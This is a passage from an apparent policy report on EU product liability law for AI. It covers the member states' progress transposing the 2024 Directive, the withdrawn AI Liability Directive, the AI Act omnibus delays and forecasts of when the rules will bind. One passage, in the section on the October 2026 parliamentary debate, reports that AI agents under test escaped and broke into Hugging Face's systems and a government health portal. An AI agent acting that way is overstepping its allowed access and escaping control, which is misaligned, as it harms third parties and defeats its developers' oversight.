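| Draft only | Slovenia | 2.1 | August 2026 | Draft prepared |
| Draft only | Sweden | 10.6 | August 2026 | Draft prepared |
| No published draft | Bulgaria | 6.4 | August 2026 | Government approval planned for September |
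| No published draft | Estonia | 1.4 | August 2026 | Bill expected in parliament in September |
| No published draft | France | 68.6 | August 2026 | Working group and consultations |
| No published draft | Ireland | 5.4 | August 2026 | First steps |
| No published draft | Latvia | 1.9 | August 2026 | First steps |
| No published draft | Romania | 19.0 | August 2026 | First steps |
| No published draft | Greece | 10.4 | August 2026 | No known step |
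| No published draft | Luxembourg | 0.7 | August 2026 | No known step |
| No published draft | Malta | 0.6 | August 2026 | No known step |
| No published draft | Portugal | 10.7 | August 2026 | No known step |
| No published draft | Spain | 49.1 | August 2026 | No known step |

The middle of the table is the least certain part, because bills can pass quickly and law firms' surveys can miss them. On 24 June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Lithuania among the countries without significant progress, and the Lithuanian parliament passed its act the next day. Faegre Drinker also listed Poland in that group, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported in June that Poland had published a draft.

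The surveys also count different things as drafts. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists published bills in only eight of Reed Smith's twelve countries, leaving out Belgium, Italy, Poland and Slovenia.

According to Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Italian government approved a bill in July 2025 asking parliament for the power to transpose 18 directives by decree. Rossi and Morales reported early in 2026 that parliament had granted the power but that the government had not published the text of a decree. The government can now adopt one without taking a separate product liability bill through parliament, so Italy could transpose the Product Liability Directive with little warning.

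The Dutch bill is going through the slower, ordinary legislative process. The government published a draft in April 2025 and sent a bill to the Council of State, its legal adviser, in October. The Council raised no objections in December, but the bill was still in parliament in August 2026. The Netherlands was one of the best prepared countries, and its bill makes only the changes the directive requires.

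### The share of the population with a new law

The 27 EU countries have a combined population of 450.2 million. The first row below counts only the four countries with a law ready, and each later row adds countries that might have finished theirs in the autumn.

| Countries with a new law on 9 December | People (millions) | Share of the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary, Lithuania, Croatia and Germany | 9.5 + 2.9 + 3.9 + 83.6 = 99.9 | 22% |
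| The same, plus the Netherlands and Slovakia | 99.9 + 18.0 + 5.4 = 123.3 | 27% |
| The same, plus Italy | 123.3 + 58.9 = 182.2 | 40% |
| The same, plus the other eight countries with drafts in August | 182.2 + 84.6 = 266.8 | 59% |

The 59% is close to an upper limit, and reaching it would have required nearly every government to finish in under four months. The true share is probably between 22% and 27%, or about 13 points higher if Italy issued its decree. Germany accounts for most of the total. The share was under 4% before the Bundestag, the German parliament, voted in October.

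Four countries are ready for the December 2026 deadline, and the other 23 will miss it if none of them finished in the autumn. France and Spain, two of the 23, together have 117.7 million people, more than the four ready countries combined.

The shares measure how many people could rely on a new national law if a product launched on 9 December harmed them in their own country. But the new rules protect almost no one on that day, even in Germany, because nearly every AI product in use was launched earlier and stays under the old rules.

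### Hungary

The Hungarian parliament adopted its law on 16 December 2025, almost a year before the deadline. The law rewrote the product liability rules in the Civil Code and kept the old ones for older products. According to Faegre Drinker, the new rules cover products placed on the market on or after 9 December 2026. That is the correct date, although the EU did not correct it in the directive until five months after the vote.

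Slovakia's law may repeat the directive's misprint. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) summarised the Slovak draft as covering products marketed *after* 9 December. If parliament kept that wording, a product launched on 9 December itself would be outside the new Slovak rules.

According to Wolf Theiss, the Hungarian law treats software, lost data and defects that arise after sale as the directive does. If a manufacturer outside the EU has no importer or representative in the EU, the victim can sue the company that stored or shipped the product. A distributor is liable if it cannot name any of these companies within a month of the victim's request.

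In Hungary, ten people with substantially identical claims can sue together if the court allows it. A representative action requires at least 50 consumers in Austria and ten in the Czech Republic. National procedural law sets these thresholds, so they will still differ after every country has transposed the directive. If an AI app injured 30 people in each country, the group would be large enough in Hungary and the Czech Republic but too small in Austria.

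Early adoption does not guarantee correct transposition, and Hungary had the highest conformity deficit of any member state in December 2025. Faegre Drinker found Hungary's act broadly in line with the directive, but that assessment does not bind the Commission or the courts.

### Germany

The German government published its first draft in September 2025 and adopted a revised bill on 17 December. In January the Bundesrat (2026), which represents the federal states, drew attention to the financial burden on manufacturers, especially component makers. The Bundestag held its first reading on 4 March, as A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) reported.

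In June, Faegre Drinker still expected the process to end in the first half of the year. The Bundestag voted on 8 October, and the act appeared in the federal gazette on 27 October, six weeks before the deadline. Thirteen months passed between the first draft and the published act, even though the government wanted to copy the directive closely and no election interrupted the work.

Linklaters identified the disclosure of evidence and the presumptions as the most difficult parts for German law. The government could have postponed them and still formally met the deadline, but the bill included both. The bill also keeps certain medicines under the separate Medicinal Products Act. Ana's insulin app is not a medicine, so its German users can rely on the new act if the app launched after the cut-off.

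The bill omits Article 12(2) of the directive, under which a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product cannot recover compensation from that company if the manufacturer waived that right by contract. The German government considered the rule unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such waivers, according to Freeman and colleagues. The Slovak draft omitted it too. The victim's rights are the same either way, but a small AI supplier should make sure the waiver is in the contract.

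*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), published on 1 December on a German site for Apple users, explains that the new product liability rules cover apps and AI systems and that users can claim for lost data.

### Austria

The Austrian government expected in August to send its proposal to parliament in the autumn. The justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October, but only for consultation, which closed on 12 November. The government must next turn the draft into a bill for parliament to debate, but it had not done so by 4 December, according to Januschewsky, who checked parliament's website.

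Austria's draft would replace the whole 1988 act rather than amend it. That is more work than adding software to a definition, but the directive leaves the ministry few decisions to make. The consultation on the draft is over, so Austria seems months away from a law.

The delay could affect a small developer like Januschewsky, whose first app for other people to use, RockerMail, starts a beta test in mid-December. If a court treated that test as a commercial supply, the app would be a gap product in Austria. An Austrian tester who lost files would then have to sue under the 1988 act, unless the new act applies retroactively from December.

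### France

On 9 December 2025, a year before the deadline, a member of the French parliament asked the justice minister when the government would present a bill. Linklaters noted on 20 January that the minister had not replied. By August the government had still published no text, though it had confirmed that it had a working group of several ministries, was consulting interested parties and was taking part in the Commission's expert group.

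Rossi and Morales thought a delay realistic in both France and Spain, because both countries have often transposed directives late and neither had a stable government. France transposed the 1985 Directive, on the same subject, almost ten years late. The involvement of several ministries could add to the delay, since Haverland and Romeijn found that coordination between ministries slowed transposition. This time, however, parliament only has to amend the Civil Code.

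Until it does, someone in Lyon injured by a new AI product has to rely on the existing articles of the Code. French law has long compensated psychological harm, as Jones Day points out, so a user who develops a medically recognised illness after months with a chatbot may not need the new rules for that part of the claim. But proving that the chatbot was defective remains harder without the new rules' presumptions.

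Spain has done even less in public. Neither Linklaters in January nor Reed Smith in August found any step towards a bill.

### The development risk defence

The clearest permitted difference between the new laws concerns the development risk defence, which covers undiscoverable defects. Finland never accepted this defence under the 1985 Directive and intends to keep refusing it. Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden have chosen to keep it, some with exceptions. Germany excludes products of genetic engineering, and Hungary limits the defence for medicines that patients use as instructed.

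The choice matters more for AI than for most products, because even careful testing can miss harmful behaviour in a large model. If an insulin app fails in a way that no known test could have revealed, its Finnish users can recover compensation, but its Swedish users may not.

CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026) reports officials' reasons in both countries. The Finnish working group accepted that the defence might help innovation and lower insurance costs, but it found the evidence for an effect on innovation uncertain. In Finland, insurers had not refused to cover unknown risks, and small firms had not withdrawn from risky fields. The group also objected that the defence would leave consumers without compensation in the cases that nobody expected.

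The Swedish report emphasised insurance, warning that without the defence, high-technology companies might, in the worst case, be unable to insure themselves against unknown risks. It also found the defence easier to accept for medicines, because a national insurance scheme covers more than 99% of those sold in Sweden. AI developers have no such scheme, so a Swede harmed by an undiscoverable defect in a chatbot would be worse off than one harmed by a medicine.

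Finland's experience counts against the Swedish warning, but it mostly involves physical products in a small market, so it is weak evidence on whether insurers would cover a model with hundreds of millions of users. Denmark kept the defence partly to stay in line with most other countries, and the Dutch government saw no sign that removing it would be desirable.

Other governments cannot simply copy Finland's exclusion now. Article 18 of the directive lets a country keep an exclusion it already has, but a new one can cover only specific categories of product, and the country must first go through a notification procedure.

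### Lower thresholds in Finland and Sweden

The presumption for technically complex products applies only if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the case. The Finnish and Swedish drafts drop "excessive". Faegre Drinker expects this to help claimants. The change could matter a good deal for AI systems, since nearly anyone who sues over a machine-learning model will face some difficulty.

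The directive does not give countries a choice on this point, so Swedish and Finnish judges may have to read "difficulties" as "excessive difficulties". A company would probably ask for that reading in its first case. The omission of "excessive" may therefore have little lasting effect, though claimants could benefit from the uncertainty until a top court settles it.

Some of the Swedish wording would make claims harder. According to CMS, a claimant who wants the court to presume both the defect and the causal link has to show that each is likely. Jones Day says the Swedish draft requires the claimant to seek disclosure before using this presumption. In Finland, requesting disclosure first is optional, though it may strengthen the case. Yet Jones Day reports that Sweden regards the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, which the EU's lawmakers had decided against.

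Companies have complained about the vagueness, and the European Justice Forum, a business group in Brussels, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. Without common definitions, neither a victim nor a developer can know in advance what counts as an "obvious malfunction" of a system that is meant to give varied answers.

### Access to evidence

The drafts differ as much on disclosure as on presumptions. Denmark's draft would let a judge order a company to compile information it already holds into new documents. A Danish claimant could ask an AI developer for a table of every incident in which its model gave a dangerous dose, even if the company had never made one.

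Finland would let judges decide only how a company presents existing evidence, and it rules out fines and enforcement by bailiffs. A Finnish developer that withholds its logs still risks the presumption that its product was defective. That presumption may work better than a penalty, because a small fine would cost less than losing the case.

Sweden relies on its existing procedural law to meet many of the directive's disclosure requirements. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive goes further than its current rules on producing documents. Jones Day considers Dutch protection for trade secrets weak because it does not apply automatically, a concern for developers whose test results and model details are valuable to competitors.

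### Distributors in Denmark

Under the directive, a shop or other distributor is normally liable only if it cannot identify a responsible company within the EU. Denmark wants to keep its older, stricter rule. Under that rule, once the victim has proved the defect, the damage and the causal link, the distributor must prove that its handling did not make the product dangerous and that it could not have been expected to discover the defect. The distributor is also directly liable to the victim for negligence by the manufacturer or earlier distributors.

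A Danish chain that sells a home robot could have to pay compensation because the developer tested the robot's AI carelessly. This would help a buyer if the developer has gone bankrupt.

The Danish government argues that its rule rests on fault, and that the directive leaves fault-based liability to the member states. The argument has some force, because the French rule that the Court rejected in 2002 made suppliers liable without fault, as manufacturers are. But a distributor liable for someone else's negligence is in nearly the same position as those suppliers. Reed Smith expects distributors to challenge the Danish rule.

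### Compensation for pain and psychological harm

Germany allows compensation for pain and suffering, and the Croatian draft included it. Because the directive leaves this compensation to national law, victims in the two countries with the same injury from the same AI system could receive quite different sums, even if both countries transposed the directive perfectly.

Psychological injury is a separate type of damage, and the directive requires it to be medically recognised. Freeman and colleagues report that the Dutch draft did not mention this condition, and Jones Day reports the same of Lithuania's. If the condition is left out, someone who suffered severe distress from a companion chatbot might be able to claim without a diagnosis. Lithuania's draft was narrower on lost data because it borrowed a definition from the EU's Data Governance Act. The Lithuanian parliament may have changed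 these provisions before it voted.

### Northern Ireland and the EFTA states

Northern Ireland left the EU with the rest of the United Kingdom but must still implement the directive by 9 December 2026. Faegre Drinker found no significant progress there in June. Once it complies, a person in Belfast will have stronger rights against an AI developer than a person in Liverpool, who will continue to rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

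Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have no deadline yet. Jones Day reported in June that the directive was still being considered for inclusion in the Agreement on the European Economic Area.

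## The legislative record of AI liability rules withdrawn or postponed before they applied

A country that misses the December deadline delays rules the EU has already settled. EU institutions can also drop, narrow or postpone a rule before it applies. Since early 2025, the Commission has withdrawn a proposed second directive on AI liability. The Parliament and the Council have deleted a civil liability clause from a directive on supply chains and postponed safety duties that would have made some claims under the 2024 Directive easier to prove.

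### What the AI Liability Directive would have done

The Commission proposed two liability directives on 28 September 2022. One became the 2024 Directive. The other, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), covered fault-based claims. It would have applied to anyone whose carelessness led an AI system to cause harm, including companies that only used the system, and to every type of damage that national law compensates. Both companies and individuals could have claimed. A job applicant rejected by biased software could have relied on this proposal but gets no compensation under the 2024 Directive.

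Someone who sues over fault normally has to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the damage. With an AI system, this means proving that the breach influenced the system's output and that the output caused the damage. The first link is very hard to prove when nobody can trace how a model arrived at its output, so the proposal would have required courts to presume it. The claimant would still have had to show that the defendant breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output caused the damage.

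Suppose Ana had discovered that the developer trained its insulin model almost entirely on data from people with a different type of diabetes. She would have had to prove that this broke the AI Act's rules on training data, that it could well have affected the dose, and that the overdose made her faint. The court would then have presumed that the poor data led to the overdose unless the developer proved otherwise, for instance by showing that a broken sensor caused it. Because the app would be a high-risk system, she could also have asked a court to order the developer to disclose evidence before she sued. If the developer disobeyed such an order during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed it was at fault.

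For systems that are not high-risk, the proposal did not provide for disclosure, and the presumption applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. An updated version that the Council of the EU circulated in 2024 also excluded cases where a person had acted on an AI system's advice, such as a chatbot's, since causation is then no harder to prove than usual.

The proposal was much more favourable than the 2024 Directive to victims of older AI systems. It would have covered any damage that occurred after the transposition deadline, regardless of when the system reached the market. The September 2026 version of Ana's app is grandfathered, but the withdrawn rules would have applied to it as soon as they were in force. People injured by grandfathered AI products therefore lost the most when the Commission dropped the proposal, because ordinary fault-based law is often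 their main alternative to the 1985 Directive.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

The European Parliament suspended work on the proposed AI liability directive until the AI Act had passed, according to its history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*. The Commission sent an updated text in July 2024. On 11 February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*.

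Parliament was still working on the proposal at the time. Axel Voss, the German conservative leading that work, planned to publish a draft report in June 2025 and hold the final vote in February 2026. The governments in the Council were the bigger obstacle, and MLex's *Timeline of EU’s AI Liability Directive takes shape* described the file as "languishing" there. Parliament was divided too, and in May 2025 its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. Two months later, Parliament's legal affairs committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

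According to Euronews (2025), technology industry representatives argued that the revised product liability rules already covered AI liability. That is largely true of harm to consumers from defective AI systems, but not of discrimination, companies' losses, or harm caused when a clinic ignores the instructions for a system that is not defective.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that more liability rules could stifle innovation and investment. Lagodinsky's *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025) answered that scrapping the directive would bring about what the Commission wanted to avoid. *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, also argued that the withdrawal denied businesses legal certainty.

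In 2022 the Commission had itself agreed with the critics. It cited a survey in which companies planning to adopt AI named liability more often than any other external obstacle (43%), and it estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. Both sides rely on predictions, because nobody has observed how such rules affect AI investment in Europe.

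Voss mainly argued that Europe could combine its 27 different liability laws. The directive would have done so only in part, because it let countries keep rules more favourable to claimants and left the definition of fault and the calculation of damages to national law. Voss also accepted that Parliament should consider dropping the directive if it could not add value (Stieffatre, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). After the announcement, however, Voss and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei wrote to the Commission proposing that it include an updated version in its next package of digital legislation (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*). The Commission did not do this, and the package postponed part of the AI Act instead.

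### How the AI Act's dates affect product liability claims

Under the 2024 Directive, breaching a mandatory safety rule can trigger a presumption that a product is defective. For AI, the obvious rules to rely on are the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover training data quality, activity logs, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. A claimant who shows that a developer failed to meet one of these requirements need not explain what went wrong inside the model. If a requirement is postponed, claimants cannot rely on it in this way until it applies.

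Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the AI Act's original timetable, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed. The regulation is known as the AI omnibus because it amends several laws at once.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
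| High-risk uses, such as recruitment or emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the date would have raised companies' costs considerably. National parliaments do not have to transpose the AI Act, but it depends on standards bodies and national offices, which were late much as parliaments are in transposing directives.

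The 16-month delay for high-risk uses affects product liability less than it seems to. Many of those uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, mainly put people at risk of discrimination or financial loss, which the 2024 Directive does not cover. Emergency triage is an exception. If a triage model's error leads a hospital to send home a patient with a heart attack in February 2027, the patient cannot argue that the developer broke the Act's rules on accuracy or oversight. Under the original timetable, those rules would have applied for six months by then.

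Claimants keep the other routes to a presumption of defect and can still rely on breaches of other safety laws. Ana's insulin app, for example, has to meet the EU's medical device rules, and a breach of those supports the presumption just as much. The postponement affects only the requirements written for AI, which would have been the easiest to match to a fault in a model.

The omnibus also moved machinery, including many robots, out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must add similar requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028. The omnibus lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where another product law gives equal protection. Neither change should hurt claimants much if the replacements are equivalent, because the presumption applies to breaches of any mandatory safety rule.

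The lawmakers did add one ban to the Act. From 2 December 2026 it prohibits AI systems that create realistic intimate images of people without their consent, including systems whose developers did not take adequate measures to prevent foreseeable misuse. The preamble gives lasting psychological harm as a reason. A victim with a medically recognised illness could argue that the ban is a safety requirement and that an image generator launched after the cut-off should be presumed defective. No court has considered whether such a ban counts as a safety requirement.

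The duties on general-purpose models are also a doubtful basis for the presumption, which requires a rule meant to prevent the particular damage. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, but they consist mostly of documentation and the management of large-scale risks.

### The AI Act's exemption for older systems

The AI Act originally exempted high-risk systems that reached the market before 2 August 2026, unless their design changed significantly afterwards. The omnibus replaced that date with the date on which the high-risk rules begin to apply. Those rules now have two start dates, so the exemption presumably covers 16 more months of launches for high-risk uses and 24 more for AI in regulated products.

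As a result, some claimants lose the help permanently. Under the original Act, the developer of the May 2027 version of Ana's app would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from August 2027. Now the app is exempt even after August 2028, until the developer significantly changes its design. The exemption could last indefinitely if the model stays the same, but an app that changes every few weeks may lose it fairly soon, because the original preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

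The two exemptions also count products differently. The 2024 Directive goes by the date of each individual infusion pump, but the AI Act's exemption covers a "type and model", according to recital 39 of the omnibus. A company that lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date can keep selling others without meeting the new requirements, provided the design does not change.

Suppose a manufacturer sells the first unit of a new infusion pump in February 2028 and delivers an identical unit to a hospital in 2031. A patient injured by the later pump can sue under the 2024 Directive and use its disclosure rules, but cannot rely on a breach of the AI Act, because the Act does not apply to that pump. Unlike grandfathering under the 2024 Directive, the AI Act's exemption has no end date, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

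The phrase "type and model" appears in the preamble, not in the article, and it fits hardware better than a hosted service. A developer might argue that all versions of a chatbot are the same model of product. That argument would fail if the new version were a significant change in design, but the omnibus does not define how much change is enough.

### The liability clause in the supply chain directive

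The EU has also removed a liability rule that it had already adopted. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains and to act on what they find. Article 29(1) obliged member states to make companies that broke these duties liable to the victims. *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* (Rühl, 2026) recounts how a 2026 revision deleted this provision, one of the most contested in the directive. No company yet had to comply with the directive, so nobody ever claimed compensation under the provision.

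The AI Liability Directive never got beyond a proposal, but Article 29(1) was already law, so governments and companies had good reason to prepare for it. Its deletion is therefore the better warning that adopting a rule does not make it final.

Rühl argues that member states should introduce civil liability for supply chains anyway, because private lawsuits have advantages as a means of enforcement. Member states could do the same for AI, since the 2024 Directive leaves fault-based liability to them. In 2022 the Commission noted that the AI strategies of the Czech Republic, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal mentioned plans to clarify liability. By August 2026 none of the five had passed the product liability law that EU law requires, so voluntary legislation on AI looks unlikely in the near future.

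### The October 2026 debate on a new liability act

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had harmed outsiders during testing, and politicians were again arguing over the withdrawn directive. The European Parliament debated the global governance of AI on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal a mistake and asked the Commission to bring the directive back, according to the S&D Group's *S&Ds on AI governance*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). She compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes.

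Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Virkkunen had said much the same at a summit in Dublin the week before (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Kokalari had helped to lead Parliament's work on the omnibus, which postponed part of that rulebook. Speaking for the Commission, Jozef Síkela told Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but met "big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the 2024 Directive already cover certain aspects of liability.

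The AI Act does not compensate people harmed by AI. Benifei, who helped negotiate it, told Soares's publication that fines can punish a company without paying its victims. Under the omnibus, fines imposed by the Commission's AI Office go to the EU budget. The Act also excludes most testing before a system reaches the market, so it offers little support to someone harmed by an escaped test agent.

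The 2024 Directive would not have helped the best-known victims of 2026 either, because only natural persons can claim under it. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the S&D Group cites another OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal. The centre-right has a stronger argument about harm to consumers from products on sale, which the 2024 Directive does address.

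Reviving the 2022 text would fill only part of this gap. It covered companies and did not require that a system be on the market. But a general-purpose agent under test would probably not be high-risk, and if it were not, its victims could not have obtained disclosure. They would also have had to prove the developer's fault, for example in how it had isolated the test machines. The act that van Sparrentak wants would have to go further. One model is strict liability for high-risk AI, which a study for Parliament recommended in July 2025 (Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*). The Commission's updated 2024 text had postponed that option, partly because AI products able to endanger the public were "not yet widely available on the market", a reason that has become much weaker in the two years since.

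Support for new rules does not follow party lines exactly. Voss belongs to the same centre-right group as Kokalari but called in the debate for an international inspection regime with liability requirements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. The liberal group held a seminar in November, and its announcement, Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), referred to gaps in EU law.

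### How long a new act would take to bind

Earlier legislative files give a rough idea of how long a new act would take. The table shows the number of calendar months from the Commission's proposal to the date the rules were due to apply, excluding delays from late transposition.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Due to apply | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages Directive | June 2013 | November 2014 | December 2016 | 42 |
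| 2024 Directive | September 2022 | October 2024 | December 2026 | 51 |
| Representative Actions Directive | April 2018 | November 2020 | June 2023 | 62 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 (first August 2026) | 80 (first 64) |

If the Commission made a proposal in June 2027, the new rules would apply between December 2030 and February 2034, most likely around 2031 or 2032. June 2027 is optimistic because the Commission has announced no plan for a proposal. Parliament asked for AI liability rules in October 2020, and the Commission took 23 months to respond. A similar wait after the October 2026 debate would move the range to between March 2032 and May 2035.

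A regulation would remove the delay in national parliaments, and CEPS recommended one for that subject in 2025. It might not be quicker overall, since the slowest law in the table is a regulation. The EU can legislate fast when governments agree. The omnibus entered into force eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, but it relieved companies and authorities of duties. The Council had still not agreed on the AI Liability Directive after more than two years.

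The rule that sets which cases a new act covers would matter nearly as much as how soon the act applies. If lawmakers copied the 2022 proposal and counted from the date of the damage, an act that applied from 2031 would cover injuries caused from that year onward by chatbots launched in 2026. If they copied the cut-off in the 2024 Directive, the act would exempt every AI system already on the market when it began to apply.

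## A forecast of when the rules will bind

The 2024 Directive will cover its first products years before any new liability act could apply. How soon it covers most AI use in Europe depends on how fast the other parliaments act and how fast new products replace old ones. The probabilities, replacement times and dates below are this report's own estimates. The tables show the inputs, so readers can change any number they disagree with and recalculate.

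### How long countries took with four earlier directives

A survival curve shows how many countries still have no law at each date after a deadline. For an EU directive, it starts at 27 and drops by one whenever a national law takes effect. Countries that have not finished count as still waiting as of the last date with data.

The most complete data is on the EU Whistleblower Directive, which countries had to write into national law by 17 December 2021. *EU Whistleblower Directive transposition took longer than expected*, by WeMoral, a company that sells reporting software, gives the date of every national law. Only Denmark and Sweden were on time. Seven countries had a law after six months and ten after a year. Another 15 finished in the second year, leaving only Estonia and Poland, and Poland was 1,013 days late.

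The first year looks worse by population than by number of countries. The ten countries that finished within a year have only 26% of the EU's population, because France was the only one of the five largest countries to finish that early. Germany and Italy each took nearly 19 months.

Only a few counts are available for the other directives. Nine countries had fully transposed the Damages Directive on cartels when the Commission sent its first letters, according to Out-Law News' *Member states warned over delay in adoption of cartel-damages law*. Nine months after the deadline the number was 23, according to IADC's *European Commission Directive on Antitrust Damages Actions* (2017), and Shearman & Sterling's *EU Antitrust Litigation* (2019) reports that every country had finished by mid-2018. Countries transposed the Representative Actions Directive on group claims more slowly. BEUC's *Collective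 Redress Two years on* (2024) reports that three countries met the deadline and five had still not finished 23 months later.

| Directive | Finished at the deadline | During the first year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | 2 of 27 | 7 after 6 months, 10 after 12 | 25 after 24 months |
| Cartel damages | 9 of 28, when the first letters went out | 23 after 9 months | 28 after about 18 months |
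| Group claims | 3 of 27 | no count | 22 after 23 months |
| Consumer credit | 4 of 27 | 11 after 10 months | not yet known |

Every member state already has a product liability law to amend, an advantage that only six had with whistleblowing. By WeMoral's dates, those six were 282 days late on average, compared with 408 days for the other 21. Six countries are too few to prove much, and Malta, which was only a week late, pulls their average down.

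### The chance of a law in each group of countries

The stage a country has reached is a better guide to its timing than the average for past directives. Germany took 13 months to go from first draft to published act. At that speed, a country that published a draft in August 2026 would finish in September 2027, nine months after the deadline, and one that publishes a draft at the start of 2027 would finish in early 2028.

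The table below gives France and Spain their own row because they are large and likely to be slow. France is due to elect a president in spring 2027, and Kaeding (2008) treats the timing of elections and the number of actors able to block a law as factors in delay. The French government has also fallen behind with its collective bills for adapting French law to EU law. It has just tabled a new 52-article bill before parliament has adopted the previous one, according to actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*. A product liability reform that joined that queue could easily wait a year. Spain has the largest backlog in the EU.

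Each cell gives the chance that a country in the group has its new law in force under slow, central and fast scenarios.

| Group | People (millions) | Dec 2026 | June 2027 | Dec 2027 | Dec 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law ready (4 countries) | 99.9 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Bill in parliament (Netherlands, Slovakia) | 23.4 | 0 / 0.5 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.9 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
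| Draft only (10) | 152.7 | 0 / 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.4 / 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.95 / 1 |
| No published draft, except France and Spain (9) | 56.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.7 / 0.9 / 1 |
| France and Spain | 117.7 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.7 / 1 |

I chose the slow numbers so that the totals would be close to those for the whistleblower directive in its first year and the group claims directive in its second. The fast numbers roughly match the cartel directive. The central numbers are between the two and rely on Germany's 13 months.

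Countries within a group differ. Poland counts as a country with a draft, but *Z tymi unijnymi przepisami Polska ma już opóźnienie* (Mroczek-Kowalik, 2026) reports that 15 EU acts still lacked the Polish law they needed in August. Poland had just implemented a directive on gender balance in company boards, 20 months late. Cutting Poland's chance for December 2027 from 0.7 to 0.3 would lower the central population share by three percentage points. Italy could be faster than its group because its government already has the power to issue a decree, but its older record is poor. König and Luetgert cite research in which over three quarters of Italian transposition measures were late, by two years on average.

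Multiplying the number of countries in each group by that group's chances gives the expected number of countries with a law. Doing the same with population and dividing by the EU's 450.2 million people gives the expected share of the population living under such a law.

| Scenario | Dec 2026 | June 2027 | Dec 2027 | Dec 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 countries, 22% of people | 7, 32% | 11, 42% | 22, 77% |
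| Central | 6, 28% | 11, 42% | 16, 60% | 25, 89% |
| Fast | 9, 38% | 17, 61% | 23, 81% | 27, 100% |

The 28% for this December is an average over possible outcomes, including an Italian decree.

### How fast new products replace old ones

The share of people using an AI product launched after the cut-off date starts near zero and grows as they switch to newer products. How fast it grows depends on the type of product.

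The simplest assumption is steady replacement. If hospitals use a device for ten years, they replace a tenth of their stock each year, so 10% of the devices in use will be new one year after the deadline and 20% after two. The share of new products is therefore the time since the deadline divided by the replacement time, up to 100%.

| Type of AI product | Replacement time, fast | Central | Slow |
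|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models, such as chatbots | 12 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| Downloadable models | 36 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| Long-lived devices, such as infusion pumps | 84 months | 120 months | 180 months |

I know of no published figures for any of these, so I guessed from how each type of product behaves. Developers replace hosted models every few months, which alone would suggest about a year. The central figure is longer because some business customers stay on fixed versions and courts may not treat every replacement as a new product. For the slow figure, I assume that an original developer's updates never make its product new, so only separately launched services count. Most users of a downloaded model will want a better one within a few years.

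AI use is also growing, and people who start using AI in 2027 will often start with a new product. That would raise the share of new products above what replacement alone would produce, so the central figures may be somewhat too low.

### One full calculation

The two parts combine in one formula:

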